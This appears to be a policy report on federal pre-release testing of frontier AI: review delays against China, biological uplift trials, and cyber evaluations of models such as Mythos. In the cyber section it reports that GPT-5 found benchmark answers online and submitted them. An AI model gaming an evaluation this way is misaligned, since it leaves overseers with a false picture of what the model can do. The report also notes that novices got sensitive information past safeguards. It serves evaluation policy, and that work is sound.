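Recent estimates put the American lead at four to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It also finds that the best open-weight models, from any country, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

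Suppose a developer spends 21 days on its own final tests. If the government starts on the same day and takes 30 days, the release is nine days late. If the government starts only when the developer has finished, the release is 30 days late. The table also shows what happens if the government misses its deadline and takes 60 days.

| Government review | Added delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead |
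|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside the developer's tests, 30 days | 9 days | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| After the developer's tests, 30 days | 30 days | 25% | 14% | 11% |
| Alongside the developer's tests, 60 days | 39 days | 32% | 18% | 14% |
| After the developer's tests, 60 days | 60 days | 49% | 28% | 22% |

A review that misses its deadline delays a release more than one that finishes on time, even if the late review runs alongside the developer's tests and the punctual one starts after them. The delay would be shorter if companies' own tests ran longer. Rasser says that developers test their products for months, and if they give the government access throughout, even a 60-day review might add no delay. But developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch. If the government has to test the final version, most of its work comes at the end, and any repairs come after that.

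Whether the delays add up also matters. If a company keeps working on its next model while the government reviews the current one, a 30-day review moves every release back by 30 days, so a seven-month lead shrinks to six months and stays there. If each review also postpones work on the next model, perhaps because the company needs revenue or user feedback, a company with four releases a year loses about four months every year, and its seven-month lead would be gone in less than two years. The first case seems closer to the truth because companies usually develop several models at once, but a small developer with one main product could be closer to the second.

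The calculation also measures the lead by public release date, but a company can use its new model internally during a review, so its research can continue. Chinese developers who rely on distillation cannot copy a model until they have access to it, so delaying the American release delays them too.

Customers can keep using the previous American model during a review. If a company releases a new model every three months and each review adds a month, its newest public model is never more than about four months old. That model would still be ahead of its Chinese competitors if the American lead were seven months, but a four-month lead, as in cyber operations, would have almost disappeared by the time the next model came out.

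A short, punctual review of a few leading models would reduce the United States' lead over China only slightly. The objection that testing erodes this lead is much stronger if the testing office often misses its deadlines, and stronger still if companies must keep waiting when it does.

### Could testing make American AI more competitive?

Some advocates go further and say that testing would help American companies. Rasser argues that companies can plan for a scheduled review but not for a sudden ban. In June 2026, for example, a government order took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days. Four 30-day reviews a year could delay releases by longer, 120 days in total, but existing customers would keep the product they already had during each delay. A shutdown takes away a product they have built their work around, and customers who fear another one may start looking for a different supplier.

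The argument's weakness is that a company could face both regular reviews and sudden bans. The June order came ten days after President Trump signed the order creating a voluntary review framework. Regular reviews replace sudden bans only if the law also limits the government's power to impose them, which is why Rasser wants Congress to establish the reviews and limit that power.

Rasser also predicts that a federal security review would help American companies sell abroad, as FedRAMP helped cloud companies sell to the government. FedRAMP is a federal program that checks the security of cloud services. Once a service has passed, other agencies can reuse the results, and Rasser credits this with speeding up the government's move to the cloud. But federal agencies have to use FedRAMP when they buy cloud services. A bank in Brazil or a ministry in Indonesia doesn't have to use an American review,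 and might not want a certificate from the US government.

Recent downloads don't suggest that buyers care much about security findings either. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, before CAISI published its results but after the company's censorship and security problems were well known. A certificate might matter more to banks, hospitals and allied governments, which have more to lose from an insecure model. Rasser gives no evidence from such buyers, so the sales benefit remains a guess.

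A related hope is that the country with the best tests will set the international standards. The CNAS report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* warns that if the United States falls behind in testing, its adversaries will shape the rules. Rasser would start by having the ten governments in an existing AI measurement network accept one another's security evaluations. Most allies would gain from such a deal because they lack the computing power, access to models and security-cleared staff to test frontier models alone. Two governments have already shared this kind of work in the joint test of Kimi K3.

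However, good tests may not be enough to win allies over. Rasser concedes that many allies are trying to depend less on American technology because they find Washington's export-control decisions unpredictable. Rasser also says Britain's institute spends about ten times as much as CAISI. If skill in testing decides who writes the standards, Britain may have a better claim to write them than the United States.

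The CNAS report bases its warning of a public backlash on a comparison with nuclear power. According to the report, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl "derailed nuclear energy development for decades." Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had a partial meltdown in 1979, and Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in 1986. The report cites a news story from 2012, when the United States approved its first new reactors since the 1970s.

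American utilities had already canceled dozens of planned reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The accident added to the industry's problems. The plant had a federal operating license, so government review had not prevented the accident. The Chernobyl accident damaged public confidence in nuclear power in the West, even though the reactor was foreign and had a different design. Similarly, an accident with a Chinese model could cause a backlash in the United States however carefully CAISI had tested the American ones. The nuclear analogy gives a good reason to prevent AI disasters and prepare for them, but it doesn't show that testing models before release would prevent many.

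### Is the race the right way to think about it?

All these replies accept that the United States should try to stay ahead of China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, attacks the belief that usually follows from this goal, which is that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions it rests on.

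One argument against testing assumes that a country can turn extra speed into a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Epoch AI's figures support only part of this. Chinese developers match each American advance, usually within months, but American developers have advanced further by then. The United States has therefore kept a lead since 2023, though no ability has stayed exclusive to it for long. This supports Abiri's case on dangerous abilities, because a country that skips safety checks gains only a few months' advantage.

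The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research Abiri cites on this point concerns environmental rules and generally finds that they have little effect on competitiveness. But a country can apply its emissions standards to imported cars as well as domestic ones, while a test before release would bind American developers and miss an open-weight model that anyone can download from a Chinese company. The car industry's experience is therefore a weak guide to how testing only one side's models would affect that side's competitiveness.

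The third is that deregulation makes a country safer. Abiri thinks it makes a country less safe, because it makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then spreads the means to make biological weapons, and eventually encourages companies to release systems that nobody can control. Each country's attempt to get ahead leaves all of them more exposed. If Abiri is right, the think tanks are making the wrong argument for testing. They should not have to prove that it helps the United States win, because the danger it addresses would exist no matter which country was ahead.

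Remler also distrusts talk of a race, but is far more hostile to China than Abiri is. Remler objects that a ranking shows officials how far behind a Chinese model is, when they need to know what it can do. A model that can run a cyberattack by itself threatens the United States even if an American model could run a better one. Officials who watch only the ranking will relax when the American lead grows and despair when it shrinks.

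On this view, the eight-month lag that CAISI found in DeepSeek V4 Pro is less important than Kimi K3's one successful attack on a simulated network. Remler would have CAISI test models from any country for specific dangerous abilities and publish the results quickly. Castro and DeepLearning.AI would object if American companies had to wait for those results, because both oppose federal control over when a company may release its product. Most of the testing Remler proposes would take place after a Chinese developer had already released its model.

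## What would the government test for in biology and chemistry, and what has such testing shown?

Think tanks that want federal testing usually put biological weapons at or near the top of their list of dangers. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an engineered pathogen can copy itself and spread around the world, while conventional weapons have local effects. Defense can also cost far more than attack. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) estimated that a university laboratory might recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion.

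Terrorist attacks with biological weapons are rare. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 in a public database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and at least half of the 36 killed nobody. One reason is that these weapons take expertise to make and use. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with botulinum toxin because its members did not understand the bacterium that produces it. Analysts worry that an AI model could supply that expertise.

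Much of what governments know about the threat is secret. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by experts from many countries, notes that key evidence about attackers and the technical problems that stop them is kept confidential to prevent misuse. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) quotes Jeff Alstott of RAND as saying in September 2023 that the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" with nonstate groups. If so, the public database understates the danger. Mouton and colleagues nevertheless worked without classified information and did not select researchers for their security clearances.

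### Three ways to test a model

Testers check whether a model can help someone plan an attack, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and troubleshoot it. The quickest method is a knowledge benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A low score is reassuring, because a model that knows less than an expert probably can't replace one. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, companies used low scores to rule out danger until 2025, when models began to beat experts on most biology benchmarks.

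A high score doesn't show whether a novice would ask the right questions, notice the mistakes or manage the work by hand. Some tests come closer to measuring practical help. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), RAND's Persaud, Lee and colleagues asked a model for step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures and used software to grade the answers. The instructions were relevant, but the researchers still had to determine how accurate the grading was.

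In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model for days or weeks. They can follow up on an answer, try jailbreaks and discover a danger that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. But the results depend heavily on who the specialists are, and an alarming answer does not by itself show uplift.

A controlled uplift trial directly measures how much the model helps. Researchers randomly assign who gets the model, so a large enough trial can separate its effect from differences in participants' skill. Because researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, they substitute a harmless task and have to judge how closely it resembles the dangerous one.

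In July 2024, government scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory also began to assess how OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024).

### Alstott's warning and RAND's first experiment

In September 2023 Alstott told a Senate subcommittee that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics." Alstott said that without safeguards, better models would eventually allow a lone actor to kill millions. The written testimony cites no experiment to support either claim.

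Four months later, other RAND researchers published an experiment on models from the summer of 2023. Mouton and colleagues formed 12 teams of three researchers and gave each team one of four roles, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. For each role, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack.

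Four experts scored the plans for biology and four others scored them for operations, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers calculated viability as the geometric mean of the two scores, √(biology × operations), which penalizes a plan that is weak in one area. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a viability score of 2.37, while an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

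Plans by teams with a model averaged 3.30, and those by teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to carry out.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because only four teams worked without a model and the teams' skills seem to have mattered more than their tools. The best score, 5.24, went to an extra team of people experienced with language models, but the researchers attributed its success to careful reading of the scientific literature. One of the two models also refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the internet. The study is therefore better evidence about the products of 2023, with their safeguards on, than about what the underlying models could do.

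Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, because the teams only wrote plans, RAND may have overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in their key findings, writing that planning an attack was beyond the models of the time and that they had not measured how far beyond.

Later in 2024, two other assessments found little effect. In its August report, CNAS called AI's effect on biological risk so far "marginal", although it expected models to become more useful, particularly for working out why an experiment had failed. It recommended regular tests covering every stage of a weapon's development, and advised officials to monitor laboratory automation, which could reduce the need for skilled people. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the National Security Commission on Emerging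 Biotechnology, a body created by Congress, concluded that as of late 2024 models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond that posed by existing sources of information.

### RAND's 2025 argument that the danger had arrived

RAND published the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues that safety assessments exaggerate how much tacit knowledge protects the public. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and cannot easily put into words, such as recognizing by eye that cells are unhealthy. Brent and McKelvey point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training, and to earlier efforts to write down how scientists construct viruses.

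Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recreating live poliovirus. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person. In the abstract of their June 2025 version, they added that it might already be too late for better benchmarks to help. Llama's open weights are one reason for concern.

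Accurate instructions are necessary for this kind of help, but they don't prove uplift, because nobody followed the models' guidance in a laboratory and the paper has no comparison group using only the internet. The Norwegian case is also an imperfect guide to biology, because making an explosive doesn't require keeping living cells healthy for weeks. The paper gives a good reason to distrust claims that novices can't succeed, but it doesn't estimate how many more would succeed with a model.

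SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, has since made a similar argument. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) write that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so officials shouldn't count on inexperience to stop an attacker.

### The trials of 2025 and 2026

AI companies started to act before the evidence was conclusive. Anthropic ran trials with novices before releasing Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found notable uplift in tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that these results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and misuse. They also criticize earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.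 An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still described the evidence on biological weapons as "limited and contested."

The largest public trial took place in a real laboratory that summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which was run for Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters turned off.

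Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Among people with models, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely as the others to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

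Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Demonstrations may teach physical skills better than text, and many novices may not have known how to use the models well. Two-fifths of the novices who had access to models never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong.

Zhang and colleagues, from the AI company Scale AI, SecureBio and other institutions, found a much larger effect on computer-based work. Their 57 participants, all biology novices, answered difficult questions or completed programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of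 the models. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with RAND to examine the conversations and notebooks of participants in the Active Site trial. Their reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, helps explain why good answers on a screen did not lead to more success in the laboratory. In one task, 56 people with models had apparently requested the right materials, but only 12 finished. Only 29 had used the right materials and method in their final attempt, and many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. Lack of manual skill therefore explains fewer of the failures than the requests had suggested. Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes.

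On this account, as many as 12 of the 29 people who had a workable plan, or 41 percent, succeeded at the hands-on stage. The original figures implied 21 percent. These 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice might not raise everyone else to the same rate. Most of the 29 still failed, so practical skill remained an obstacle. But the reanalysis weakens any claim that the 2025 trial shows that current models are safe, because part of what held participants back was an error that developers have since reduced.

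In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The physician Céline Gounder writes that there were five cases and that no law required Anthropic to act on them (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). The cases do not establish that anybody was building a weapon, because research that could support one may have a legitimate purpose. They do show that the users who worry a developer may be trained scientists, a group that neither large trial studied.

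### How a small trial can miss a real effect

A trial can easily fail to detect a real effect. Suppose that 10 percent of novices can complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 30 percent can with a model. A tester who does not know this recruits 40 people and gives the model to 20 of them.

On average, two people will succeed without the model and six with it. Suppose the trial produces exactly that result. If the model were useless and the same eight people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still put six or more of them in the model group about 12 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if this probability is below 5 percent, so the tester would report no significant difference.

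To reach that threshold, eight people in the model group would have to succeed instead of six. A trial of this size would detect the tripling only about one time in three, compared with about four times in five for a trial with 60 people in each group.

The Active Site trial had more people than that, but too few of them succeeded. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group would finish the core tasks. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. The trial is decent evidence against a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but it cannot rule out a doubling of the odds.

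RAND's 2024 study had a similar weakness. Its published statistics imply that the models would have had to change the average score by about one point on the nine-point scale for the result to be statistically significant.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

The main studies asked different questions, so their answers can differ without any of them being wrong.

| Study | Models | Users | Task | Comparison | Finding |
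|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Summer 2023 | Researchers playing attackers | Write an attack plan | Internet only | No significant difference |
| Brent and McKelvey | 2024 | The researchers themselves | Question the models about making a virus | None | Accurate guidance |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Novices | Laboratory work | Internet only | No significant difference in finishing |
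| Zhang and colleagues | Early to mid-2025 | Novices | Questions and computer tasks | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate |

The two trials with novices used similar models and the same baseline, so their results most likely differ because the tasks did. Answering a question takes one step, but laboratory work takes several, and a failure at any of them can ruin the whole experiment. If three independent steps each have a 40 percent chance of success, only 6.4 percent of people will complete all three. A model that raised each chance to 50 percent would nearly double that figure, to 12.5 percent, but a trial in which hardly anyone finishes would probably not detect the increase.

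Alstott's warning was more accurate as a forecast than as a description of 2023. The claim about existing models may have been true in the weak sense that a model can "assist" an attacker by repeating what is already online, but the public evidence from that year does not show that models made attacks easier than the internet did. Since then, models have become far better at biology, and novices have done much better with them on computer-based tasks. No public experiment has come close to showing that a lone novice could cause a pandemic. Even the Active Site trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and its participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

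A government tester could not fit an eight-week trial into a 30-day review, even without counting the preparation. According to METR's account of the Active Site trial, it cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running.

METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether benchmark scores predict how much a model helps people in practice. Testers could still run the benchmarks on each new model before its release. This seems sensible for models that a company can restrict after release, but not for open-weight ones.

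### Chemical weapons and specialized tools

The evidence on chemical weapons is much thinner. The most familiar example is a 2022 experiment in which researchers rewarded a drug-discovery AI model for toxicity. Within six hours it generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, some apparently deadlier than known chemical weapons. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, still used this example and added that many scientists consider current protections sufficient.

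The experiment shows that software can propose dangerous molecules, but an attacker would still have to make and deliver one. It also used a specialized program, so it provides little evidence about whether a chatbot would help a novice. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* covers chemical and biological attacks together, but the language-model progress it cites is in tests of biological-weapons expertise and general scientific reasoning. The RAND, Active Site and Scale AI studies all used biological tasks.

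Chemical weapons deserve attention even though there are few studies of them. Brent and McKelvey's best real example of an untrained person mastering a dangerous technique, the Norwegian bomb-maker, comes from chemistry. But a chemical attack cannot spread from person to person, which is a good reason to test for biological risks first when testers and money are scarce.

Specialized tools matter in biology too. Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) distinguished between general-purpose models, which can give more people access to biological knowledge, and biological design tools, which may increase what skilled people can do. An office that tests only chatbots would miss the design tools. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends that CAISI lead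 tests of the design tools as well, including noncommercial ones. The 2024 CNAS report went further and suggested considering licenses for a few of them if they ever approach catastrophic capabilities.

### Checking DNA orders

Most of these groups do not expect model testing to be enough. Their most common additional proposal is to check orders for synthetic DNA, which a person may need to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The company that receives an order compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, examines any match and verifies that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy the DNA. This check works the same way whether the customer got advice from an American model, a Chinese model or a textbook.

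Alstott asked for such rules in 2023, in the testimony that also proposed independent assessments of frontier models. The rules would have required suppliers of synthetic DNA and makers of the machines that produce it to verify their customers, and would have required screening of sequences above a minimum length. The 2024 CNAS report recommended stronger screening by DNA suppliers and by cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers. Most cloud laboratories already checked for malicious orders, though some did not.

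Harvard's Belfer Center explains that American rules improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier, so an attacker can look for a careless one. The center recommends verifying customers, detecting orders that someone has split to avoid notice, and requiring companies to report suspicious activity. Some of Microsoft's redesigned toxins got past the screening software, so the government would need to test that software as well as the AI models.

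Screening DNA orders does not stop a chemical attack, or a biological attack by someone who already has the pathogen. The Belfer Center also recommends detecting outbreaks faster, for example by monitoring wastewater. This would give health officials more time to respond to natural outbreaks and to biological attacks, however the attacker obtained the pathogen.

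## What would the government test for in cyber operations, and what has such testing shown?

Cyber tests are much easier to run than biology trials. Testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer, where it harms nobody, and a program can immediately check whether the attack worked. The same quick feedback helps developers train models in these skills, as Withers (2025) notes in *Tipping the Scales*, a CNAS report on how AI may change the balance between attackers and defenders. As a result, the tests soon become too easy for the models.

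### Finding a flaw, using it and moving through a network

Finding a vulnerability means spotting a programming mistake that an attacker could use. Exploit development means turning a known vulnerability into a working attack, which might crash the program or run the attacker's own code. To steal data or shut down a company, an attacker usually also has to work through many steps, moving from one computer to the next.

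People often confuse finding vulnerabilities with exploiting them. At a Senate hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). An anonymous official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time (Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

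Testers often start with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. To measure exploit development, CAISI uses ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. For each one, CAISI gives the model the flawed version of the software and the patch that fixes it, then scores how much control the model gains over the software.

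Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers, to test models on intrusions. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI estimates that the full 32-step attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 on this network.

The ability to find vulnerabilities is the hardest of the three to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), no benchmark for finding flaws in source code is still difficult enough to distinguish between the best models. Analysts have to rely on the results companies get when they use the models on their own software.

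### What the tests of Mythos found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model had found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave a small group of companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first.

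AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the first government results. Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the attack on The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

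CAISI published its own scores for Mythos in July, in its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

| Model | Exploit development score | Capture-the-flag challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos was far better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the capture-the-flag challenges, though the difference is small enough to be chance. A government that used only one of these tests to decide which models were dangerous could therefore treat the two models very differently depending on which test it chose.

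Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. It estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Among 21 organizations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the companies were also searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding.

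The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so it may have had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at this work, and that Mythos's main advantages are probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious. Those advantages matter because people have to check what a model reports.

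### Why the same model can get different scores

A model's score depends partly on the tools that testers give it. Withers cites Google researchers who improved models' performance on a vulnerability-finding test 20-fold by adding standard coding tools and letting the models correct their own mistakes. Finding a good setup can take time. METR had six days to test OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. It substantially improved the model's performance in that time and thought there was still much room for improvement.

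Computing time matters too. Testers measure it in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, each about three-quarters of a word. UK AISI found that every doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by roughly the same amount. Suppose a model solves 40 percent of a set of tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and each doubling adds five percentage points. With a budget of *T* million tokens, its success rate is

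40 + 5 × log₂(*T* / 2.5) percent.

With 50 million tokens, the rate is about 62 percent. If the government set its danger threshold at 50 percent, the model would fall below it on the small token budget and above it on the large one. Raising the rate another five points would take 50 million more tokens per attempt, so thorough testing quickly becomes expensive.

Test results depend heavily on how many tokens a model can use. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a human expert up to about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed as often on tasks that would take up to about 14 hours. A foreign intelligence service might spend more on an attack than a government tester spends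 on a test, so even a careful evaluation may underestimate what a model can do.

Other testing errors overstate a model's ability. CAISI found that GPT-5 had searched the internet for solutions to challenges in a public benchmark and submitted the answers it found. Testers have to read the transcripts to catch this, which IFP says can mean going through hundreds of pages.

A government that tests a model weeks before its release may be testing a weaker version than customers will get. AISI's April results came from an early version of Mythos, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports results for the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. This version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that the early version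 had failed to complete, in three of ten.

By then AISI was running out of hard tests. Mythos always solved the six longest tasks in AISI's set of narrower challenges, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI is now building harder simulations, some with active defenders.

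IFP's May 2026 budget for CAISI assumes that tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates," so most of the engineers can later move to other work. That looks much too optimistic for cyber operations. An office that tests hacking ability will probably need to keep building new tests as long as models keep improving.

### *Tipping the Scales* on attack and defense

A test can show how good a model is at hacking, but not whether attackers or defenders will gain more from the model. Attackers have traditionally had the advantage because defenders must protect every system, while an attacker needs only one way in. Withers thinks AI has so far reduced this advantage by helping defenders watch large networks and respond quickly, but gives three reasons why that could change.

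The cost of running the best models can favor attackers. If a thorough search of one program for flaws costs $1,000, a company that depends on 1,000 programs has to spend $1 million to search them all, while an attacker can choose ten and spend $10,000. The attacker's advantage is smaller when many companies use the same program, because a single search and patch can protect all of them. Withers also notes that the price of any given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, though attackers may have moved on to a better model by the time defenders can afford the old one.

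Withers also worries about models that could carry out an entire attack without human help. Sophisticated attacks now take months to prepare, which may be why they played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If a model could prepare such an attack quickly, a government could time it to support its army, and diplomats would have less time to stop the conflict from escalating. In September 2025 Withers called such a model "speculative." The Last Ones has since shown that models can complete long attacks on undefended networks.

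The third reason is that AI systems are unreliable. An attacker can usually try again after a failure, but a defender whose AI system installs a faulty patch may shut down its own business.

Withers does not predict that attackers will win, and says the report gives this outcome more space because it would be so destabilizing, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) also finds no single answer to whether AI will favor attackers or defenders, and lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict.

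This uncertainty is a good reason to measure more than whether an attack succeeds. Withers wants testers to compare a model's cost and speed with those of human experts, existing tools and foreign models. Withers also asks Congress to give a government body the right to test frontier models or compel tests. That goes further than the contingency plan in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which Withers co-wrote two months later.

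### Why cyber got the first formal federal test

Mythos largely explains the timing of the government's tests. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported in May that the White House had begun to rethink its hands-off approach to AI after Anthropic announced Mythos. President Trump's June order put the NSA in charge of a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Officials had completed the voluntary testing framework by early August, weeks after AI agents broke into real companies (Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

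IFP cites the arrival of Mythos as proof that the government was "largely unprepared." Its example is that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went weeks without access to the model. That is good evidence of poor preparation, but a test score would not have given the agency access.

Cyber operations were also a practical place to start because the government already had hacking experts at the NSA, its own computers were at risk, and testers could score attacks automatically. Biology had no comparable shock in 2026, and in November NIST was still drafting its guidance on measuring uplift.

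### Should the tests be secret?

Keeping a test secret prevents developers from training their models on it and models from finding the answers online. A secret test can also draw on what the NSA knows about foreign hackers and unpatched vulnerabilities. Publishing a test built on those vulnerabilities would help attackers.

The case for secrecy is especially strong for encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models and handle an encryption crisis. CAISI's published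 tests suggest that it can do at least some of the red-teaming, but it has far less code-breaking experience than the NSA.

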